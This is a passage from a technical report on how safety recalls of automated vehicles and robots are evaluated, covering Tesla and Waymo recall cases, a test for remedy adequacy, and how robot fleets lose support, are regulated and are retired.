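The mix of crash types hardly changed, which suggests that the remedy didn't work well against only one type, although 20 crashes are too few to reveal a moderate shift. The mix would also have stayed the same if the remedy had reduced all three types equally. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the remedy. Comparing the two groups could still mislead, because owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who don't.

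NHTSA's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver and measured when the warnings began, before and after the remedy. It found no difference. A test like this takes days and does not require waiting for crashes. It checks only one part of the remedy under one condition, but it can show that the part makes no difference under that condition.

Another part of the remedy was optional. With Autopilot's original controls, a driver who accidentally turned the wheel could cancel the automatic steering without noticing, while the cruise control kept the car moving. A new setting cancelled both, so the driver could feel the car slow down. But Tesla left this setting off in cars that received the remedy as an update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving.

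A recall with a 95% completion rate can therefore achieve little. If 95% of cars receive an optional feature, 30% of their owners turn it on, and the feature prevents 60% of the crashes it targets when on, the recall prevents 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60, or about 17%, of those crashes. These figures are invented, but NHTSA asked Tesla for the actual weekly number of cars with the setting on. A lower arm speed on the example robots would have the same weakness if a shift manager could switch it off before a busy weekend.

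NHTSA also objected that Tesla had since changed the remedy by adjusting the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce skidding on wet roads and crashes in turning lanes. These updates may have made the cars safer, but they make the recall harder to evaluate, because a fall in crashes could come from either the updates or the remedy. Waymo's hotfix is hard to evaluate for a similar reason, since the same release included other improvements to driving around school buses.

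Both NHTSA documents date from the start of the query and describe concerns rather than conclusions. The letter gave Tesla until 1 July 2024 to answer.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's remedy for closed freeways failed more visibly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that the company's Field Safety Committee reviewed six incidents in late April 2026 in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and seven more in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving and filed recall 26E035 on 12 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 affected units and describes the planned remedy as software that would detect construction zones and avoid entering them.

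Waymo began installing that software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips nine days later. Rivers reports from the recall documents that its cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when cars drove into an active construction zone. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. On 10 November, another car briefly tried to overtake police on the shoulder while they were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

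NHTSA's school bus query depends on rates, but in this case individual incidents are informative. Waymo had promised software that would avoid construction zones, but on 9 November three of its cars entered one. The June remedy may still have prevented many other entries. To find out, investigators would need to know how many closures the cars encountered before and after June. They would also need to know whether the count of eight starts on 1 October because the problem began then or because Waymo's review did.

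Because the three incidents happened on one day, it also matters how quickly Waymo could stop a fault from repeating. When one car drives into a construction zone, the company can mark that stretch of road as closed for every other car within minutes, provided that a person or a system recognises the first entry as a mistake. The example fleet could likewise block an aisle for its other robots right after one comes too close to a person there.

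California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then removed freeway trips from its service nationwide. On 20 November it announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the recall.

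Rivers reports that each November recall covered 4,488 cars, spanning the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 cars, probably a mix-up with the June recall, for which NHTSA's letter gives that figure. Dividing incidents by the smaller number would make November's rate look 16% higher than it was.

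The state acted within days of the incidents, whereas NHTSA opened its school bus query almost a year after the fix. A permit holder can lose permission before anyone knows why a remedy failed, so the company has to show that its cars are ready to return. But a ban also stops the many trips that would have gone well. If Waymo is right that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, some passengers may now make those trips less safely. However, that figure is an average for all roads, so it is weak evidence of the danger to a construction worker behind a row of cones, and Waymo had already had one chance to correct this fault.

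A ban is also much easier to check than a software remedy, because a single freeway trip in the logs would show that Waymo had broken the ban.

In both the school bus fault and the police signal fault, a car stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. The causes may be unrelated, but a maker that sees the same pattern in a new setting should check whether its earlier remedy was too narrow.

### A test of remedy adequacy

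Suppose the maker of the example fleet recalls its robots because the arm sometimes moves fast towards a person reaching between two shelves. This has happened about once every 2,000 reaches, and a retrained policy is meant to correct it. Before releasing the new version, the maker writes down six checks and what would count as failing each one.

| Check | Evidence | The remedy fails if |
|---|---|---|
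| Scope | The recall describes the dangerous behaviour, whatever causes it | It covers only one cause, and others produce the same behaviour |
| Reach | Each robot reports its version and whether the correction is active | A robot is working without it, or a customer can turn it off |
| Direct test | 300 staged reaches on each hardware revision, including the scenes that went wrong | The arm moves fast towards the dummy in any of them |
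| Field rate | The scanner counts fast approaches and reaches, before and after | The rate has not fallen at least tenfold |
| Cause | Engineers explain every later event within five working days | The events show a cause that the remedy doesn't address |
| Permanence | Every later version repeats the direct test | The fault returns, or somebody weakens the correction |

The scope check would have drawn attention to Waymo's remote assistants, and the reach check to Tesla's optional setting. The direct test has to be run on the old policy as well. If the old policy also passes all 300 scenes, the scenes don't reproduce the fault, so the new policy's passing them doesn't show that the fault was fixed.

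The maker needs to show that fast approaches in the field now happen less than once in 20,000 reaches. By the rule of three, 60,000 reaches without one are enough for 95% confidence. If people reach between shelves near the robots 3,000 times a day across the fleet, that takes 20 days, which fits within the four weeks before the next version. If the remedy did nothing, about 30 fast approaches would occur in that time, so the maker would know within a day or two. If it made the fault a hundred times rarer, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in the 60,000 reaches. If one occurs, the maker can extend the test to about 95,000 reaches, provided that it set this rule in advance.

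Retraining a policy makes a fault rarer but seldom eliminates it, so the check measures how often the fault occurs. When the correction is to a fixed rule, a single recurrence shows that it has failed. An example is a change to the safety computer meant to ensure that the arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s with something in reach.

Until the robots pass all six checks, the interim restriction should stay in place wherever people work near the shelves. But a robot kept away from people can't supply evidence about reaches. The maker can therefore lift the restriction first in a few warehouses where the arm runs at low speed, have the scanner record both the policy's commands and the arm's movements, and extend the release to more warehouses as the number of recorded reaches grows. The test should end after a set number of reaches, not on a set date, because a warehouse that closes for two weeks in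 August adds nothing to the 60,000. Similarly, a summer without school buses adds little to the evidence about Waymo's cars.

A customer or insurer that writes the six checks into a contract should also ask for the raw counts of reaches and fast approaches. A maker that reports only a percentage improvement could have measured it from an unusually bad month.

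## End of support and withdrawal from service

A robot can lose its support years before it wears out. Its computer may be unable to run the newer policy, the mobile network it uses may shut down, or its maker may stop issuing fixes or go out of business. The robot usually still moves afterwards, so its owner has a reason to keep using it, but any fault discovered later may never be fixed. European law now sets minimum support periods for security fixes and makes companies liable for injuries caused by a missing update, but neither rule guarantees that a nine-year-old robot will get a corrected policy.

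### When the computer is too small for the new policy

Tesla sold millions of cars with its Hardware 3 computer between 2019 and 2023, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says It Will Need To Build Micro Factories*. It had told buyers since 2016 that its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving (FSD), and it charged up to $15,000 for the software. Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026) estimates that roughly 4 million cars may need a new computer. Elon Musk has admitted that Hardware 3 cannot run FSD without a supervising driver, because it has one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4.

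Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored numbers, limits the size of a network that has to react quickly. If a computer reads 400 gigabytes a second and the policy needs all its weights for each of 20 decisions a second, the weights can take up at most 20 gigabytes. A computer with one-eighth of the bandwidth is limited to 2.5 gigabytes, and no software update can raise that limit.

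In April 2026, Tesla offered people who had bought FSD a trade-in credit or a retrofit with a new computer and cameras, according to Quartz (2026). Musk said service centres would be too slow and proposed "microfactories" in large cities, without giving a date. In July he suggested waiting for a later chip that was not yet in production. On its October earnings call, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about when owners would get a clear plan but answered lower-ranked ones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

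Meanwhile, Tesla compressed its newer network to fit the old Hardware 3 computer. The news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026) describes this version, v14 Lite, as essentially the last upgrade the chip will get. Tesla released it widely on 21 July 2026, after Hardware 3 cars had run version 12.6 for about 16 months. Within two weeks, owners were reporting overheated computers, according to 凤凰网's *主板烧到96℃能煎蛋！特斯拉老车主破大防：别更FSD V14 Lite* (2026). One screen showed a circuit board at 96°C. In some cars, FSD switched itself off until the driver had parked and let the computer cool, and at least one owner was told that the whole computer needed replacing.

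These reports don't give a failure rate, and some old computers would have failed that summer whatever software they ran. But the concern applies directly to robots that run learned networks on ageing computers. A compressed policy is a new policy, so the maker has to repeat its tests, and should run them on the oldest computers in the fleet, for a full shift, in the hottest warehouse. The robot also needs a warning of overheating early enough to put down a box it is holding above a shelf, because it has no driver to take over as a Tesla does.

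### When the network closes first

Toyota's Safety Connect called for help automatically after a crash. It used the 3G mobile network, which North American operators closed in 2022. In *3G NETWORK RETIREMENT*, Toyota told owners that the service would end on 1 November of that year and that no retrofit was available. The affected models include the 2019 4Runner, so some cars lost the function when they were three or four years old.

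Other carmakers' customers fared differently. According to Consumer Reports, cars with General Motors' OnStar kept crash notification after a software update. Stellantis let some owners pay for a 4G upgrade that kept some remote services working, but those cars still lost crash notification. Whether a car kept crash notification depended on modem choices engineers had made years earlier.

Europe faces the same problem with eCall, which dials 112 after a serious crash. European law has required it in new types of car since 31 March 2018, but no law obliged operators to keep the 2G and 3G networks it uses. A study described in the European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026) estimates that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall. Add-on devices are not expected before 2030, and the study recommends that each country keep one older network until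 at least then. Sweden plans to close both networks by the end of 2027, according to Belkow's *Analys av EU:s rapport om äldre eCall i fordon* (2026), written for the Swedish Transport Agency. In Germany, Vodafone will close 2G to most users in September 2028 but keep it open for critical uses such as eCall until 2030, according to Euro Security's *NG eCall*.

Some cars already have a 4G modem and need only new software to stay connected after 2G and 3G networks close. Volvo Cars' *Connected services after the 2G and 3G phase-out* says that its cars from model year 2016 or earlier lose all connected services, while some later ones can keep them with an upgrade. Cars that rely on 4G may eventually lose service too. The research firm Omdia expects operators to start retiring 4G from 2030, according to Evertiq's *4G-släckningen kan slå hårdare mot bilindustrin än 2G och 3G* (2026).

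A robot maker can avoid much of this by putting the mobile modem in a gateway that serves the whole warehouse. The example fleet would then need 40 new gateways when a network closes, instead of 1,000 new modems inside robots.

### When the maker stops or fails

The German group Vorwerk closed Neato, its American maker of robot vacuums, in 2023 and said it would keep Neato's cloud service running for at least five years. It ended the service about two and a half years later. The vacuums still clean when somebody presses the button, but owners can no longer schedule or control them through the app. This is an annoyance with a vacuum, but a warehouse robot that kept its map of forbidden areas in the cloud could lose a safety function in the same way.

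Unlike Vorwerk, which was still in business when it broke its promise, Embodied could not choose to keep its service running. The California company made Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children. In December 2024 it announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it was closing. Moxie's conversation ran on remote servers, so the robot would stop talking when they shut down, and the company gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Embodied then issued a last update that let owners connect Moxie to software on their own computer. Moxie could keep talking only if its owner installed the update before the servers closed and had the skill to set up the software.

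The consequences were worse for people with the Argus II, an implant from Second Sight that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals through a small processor to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people had the implant when Second Sight stopped making it in 2019, and the company laid off most of its staff in 2020. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2022 that users could not get repairs or replacement parts. If the processor broke, a user could permanently lose that vision while the electrodes remained in the eye.

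The Moxie and Argus cases are relevant to any robot that people depend on, although neither product relied on a learned policy to move. Moxie's owners needed software that worked without the company, and Argus users needed spare parts and someone who knew how the device worked.

### What the law requires

| Rule | What the maker owes | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Fixes for security weaknesses | At least five years, unless people will use the product for less |
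| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injuries from a defect, including a missing safety update | Ten years from sale (25 for injuries that are slow to appear) |
| US vehicle recall law | A free remedy for a safety defect | 15 years from the first sale (five for tyres) |
| US law on connected medical devices | A plan for finding and correcting security weaknesses | No fixed period |

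The main duties of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Article 13 of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), sets a five-year minimum for security support. A maker should offer more if it can reasonably expect people to use the product for longer, according to the compliance guide Sorena. A robot built to last ten years should therefore get about ten years of security fixes. Buyers must be able to see the support end date at the time of purchase.

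The Act excludes type-approved road vehicles, medical devices, certified aviation products and marine equipment, most of which have their own security rules. It also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, and spare parts identical to the ones they replace. It covers warehouse robots, household humanoids and robot vacuums, but not driverless taxis or surgical robots.

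Even for a covered robot, the duty concerns vulnerabilities, which the European Union defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. That includes a setup channel that lets an attacker take over the arm, but not a policy that mistakes a forearm for a carton. A maker could therefore meet all its duties under the Act without ever correcting the policy's mistake.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, comes closer to covering that fault. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product.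 That defence fails if the product is defective because it lacks updates needed for safety, and the maker had control over supplying them.

The definition of control includes simply being able to supply updates. A maker that can still update its robots may therefore be liable for failing to provide an update even after its advertised support has ended. However, the directive does not require anyone to issue the update, and courts will have to decide how far a printed end-of-support date lowers the safety that people can expect. A maker could perversely cut its own access to old robots so that it could no longer update them, but whether this would avoid liability is untested.

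The directive compensates people and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a worker with a crushed hand could claim but a warehouse could not claim for damaged pallets. If the maker no longer exists, member states may set up compensation schemes but do not have to.

US vehicle law has the longest guarantee, which Congress extended from ten years to 15 in 2015. A carmaker must still provide remedies after filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, though it may have little money to do so. The guarantee covers only safety defects, so Hardware 3 owners can't use it to demand the self-driving they paid for.

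Since March 2023, Congress has required makers of connected medical devices to submit a security plan with each new application. The FDA also asks them to list each software component in a device and the date its support ends. An international group of regulators that includes the FDA defines a legacy device as one that cannot reasonably be protected against current threats, whatever its age. The group recommends that makers announce the end of support well in advance, so that hospitals can replace the device or knowingly accept the risk. No federal law requires a list of software components for a warehouse robot, but a buyer could ask for one, because a ten-year-old robot may depend on an operating system whose support ended in year six.

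### Freezing, restricting or disabling

Freezing a policy means leaving the last version in place permanently. Its one real advantage is that evidence about that version has time to accumulate. In the example fleet, a year without serious injuries on one frozen version gives an upper bound on the serious-injury rate about 13 times lower than the bound from a release that runs for four weeks without one.

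The warehouse keeps changing after the policy is frozen, so drift continues, and each newly discovered security hole stays open. Repairs also become harder. If the only replacement camera on sale has a wider lens, the maker would normally retrain the policy for it, but a frozen policy needs the original part. Somebody still has to count close approaches and reset the runtime monitor's thresholds. If the count doubles, the operator has no new version to install and can only restrict the robots or stop using them.

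Restricting a robot limits where, when or how fast it works. The example robots could be confined to aisles closed to people, with the arm limited to 0.25 m/s and no outside connection. Limits in the safety-rated layer keep working after the maker's support ends, whereas a rule on a notice board depends on the shift manager to enforce it. The maker has to test the policy at the lower speed before support ends.

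Disabling a robot remotely ends the danger from its movements, but the command must not take effect while the robot is holding a box or blocking a fire exit. Remote disabling also gives attackers a way to stop a whole fleet at once, and it can't reach robots that are offline. A local timer could solve the offline problem by requiring each robot to renew its permission to operate every few months. If the timer runs out, the robot should switch to restricted operation rather than shut down, because otherwise a server failure could halt working robots.

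For people who depend on a machine, disabling it may be the most dangerous option. Suppose a home robot that helps someone out of bed injures its user once in 10,000 lifts, while a relative lifting without equipment does so once in 2,000. Switching off the robot would make each lift five times as likely to injure the user. A maker should estimate the real figures before deciding whether to disable the robot. A replacement or a trained carer has to be in place before the robot is switched off, and a user who understands the risk may reasonably prefer an unsupported robot to none.

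### Retiring a fleet step by step

1. **Set the criteria early.** The maker and the customer agree at the time of sale what will end a robot's service. Examples are a safety fault that its computer cannot run the correction for, a security hole that nobody can close, or a safety-rated part that is no longer available.
2. **Give notice.** Owners need the date, the functions they will lose and the number of the last version, ideally a year or more ahead. Toyota stopped selling annual renewals of Safety Connect 13 months before it ended and sold only monthly ones after that, so few customers paid for service they could not get.
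3. **Test a last version.** A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours will appear about 40 times if the last version runs for two years. This version therefore deserves longer tests and a slower staged rollout than any before it.
4. **Remove the need for the cloud.** Maps, forbidden areas, logs and the stop function have to work locally. The maker can check by disconnecting one warehouse for a month. It also has to look for certificates that expire. Under Uptane, for instance, a robot refuses every update once the signed timestamp is out of date, including one from a rescuer.
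5. **Copy the records, then erase the robot.** A robot's storage may hold images of workers, building maps, network passwords and notes from earlier tasks. Safety logs should go to an archive first, because a European court can presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
6. **Revoke credentials.** The operator cancels the robot's access to the fleet server, doors and lifts, along with every remote operator's access to the robot. Otherwise, anyone who buys it second-hand might be able to enter the old owner's network.
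7. **Control resale and parts.** A buyer should receive the service record, the open recalls and the operating domain, and register as the new owner. A robot approved for closed warehouses should not reappear in a shop. Used safety computers need their old settings cleared and a new stopping test after installation.

A scrapped robot also needs its battery removed and its joints secured, because an arm without power can drop when somebody releases a brake.

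These steps combine practices used for cars, medical devices and ordinary computing. No robot maker has yet published an account of taking a large fleet of general-purpose robots through all the steps.

### Who pays for the last years

Support costs more per robot as a fleet shrinks because most of the total cost stays the same. Suppose engineers, test robots and computing cost $1.5 million a year. That is $1,500 per robot with 1,000 in service, but $5,000 when only 300 remain. At that point, the maker would rather sell the remaining customers a new model.

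The oldest remedy is source-code escrow, in which the maker deposits its code with an independent agent, who releases it to customers if the maker fails. For a learned policy, code alone is nearly useless. A successor also needs the weights, the training data, the numbers that scale each joint's movements, the test scenes and the right to use any model that the policy was built on. A successor with the weights but not the data can keep the policy running but can't retrain it safely, because replay requires the old demonstrations. A good contract would have an outside engineer rebuild the current version from the deposit once a year and compare its output with the original's.

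The successor must also be able to sign updates. Handing over the maker's secret keys would create a new target for thieves. It would be safer for the escrow agent to hold one of several Root keys, so that the agent and a second keyholder can together authorise the successor's own key.

Escrow provides the means but not the money, which a bond supplies. The maker sets aside funds at the time of sale, much as mining companies do for restoring land. Two years of late support for the example fleet would cost $3 million, or $3,000 per robot. A bond covering only collection and safe disposal might need $1,000 per robot. One objection is that bonds burden start-ups most, but start-ups are also the most likely to leave robots behind. A small bond for withdrawal seems easier to justify as a legal minimum, and customers who want longer support could pay for it by contract.

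Third-party maintenance works well for brakes and gearboxes, but maintaining software is riskier for the firm that does it. Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Such a firm can avoid liability for a defect in a part it did not affect. That defence is useful to a firm that replaced a robot's wrist, but much weaker for one that retrained the policy, because one network controls everything the arm does. Few independent firms are likely to accept that risk without insurance or an indemnity from the customer.

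If approvals expired, robots would lose permission to work among people after a set period unless somebody showed that they still met their safety claims. Aviation already works roughly this way, with regular airworthiness reviews. A maker might let approvals lapse to force customers to buy new machines, so operators and independent firms should also be able to apply for renewal. When an approval expires, the robots should be restricted before they are shut down. Expiring approvals would be a poor fit for implants or care robots unless a replacement was ready.

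### The example fleet in year nine

Suppose the maker sold all 1,000 robots in Europe in January 2028, so that year nine is 2036. It promised ten years of security fixes. But 600 of the robots have an older computer that cannot run the current policy, and the maker wants to stop correcting the old policy.

A new computer costs $6,000 installed, or $3.6 million for all 600 robots. They will work another 2.4 million hours in their remaining two years, so the upgrade costs only $1.50 per hour of work. Inspection records might show that 200 of them have weak brakes and loose wrists. Retiring those and upgrading the other 400 would cost $2.4 million. The retired robots would also supply parts. If head cameras fail at 3% a year, the 800 robots left in the fleet will need about 48 replacements over two years, which the 200 retired robots can provide.

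The upgraded robots are a new combination of old arms and a new computer, so the maker has to test the policy on them again. Comparing them with the newer robots at the two-point margin in the example change plan takes about 15 hours with ten test robots. Until the tests finish, the 400 upgraded robots should work only in aisles closed to people.

If the maker fails halfway through the year, the outcome depends on what the customers bought in 2028. With a $3 million bond and a deposit that somebody has rebuilt every year, a successor could support the 800 robots until the end of year ten. With a bond for withdrawal alone, the customers could run the last tested version under restrictions and then have the robots collected. With neither, each of the 40 warehouses would have to decide what to do with machines that still work, and the busiest would face the most pressure to leave them running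 at full speed.

The directive's ten-year period ends in January 2038. A worker injured after that could still sue under national negligence rules, but would have to prove fault, and the company may no longer exist. The buyer can prevent this gap by making approval to work near people expire on the same date and writing that condition into the purchase contract while the maker still wants the sale.
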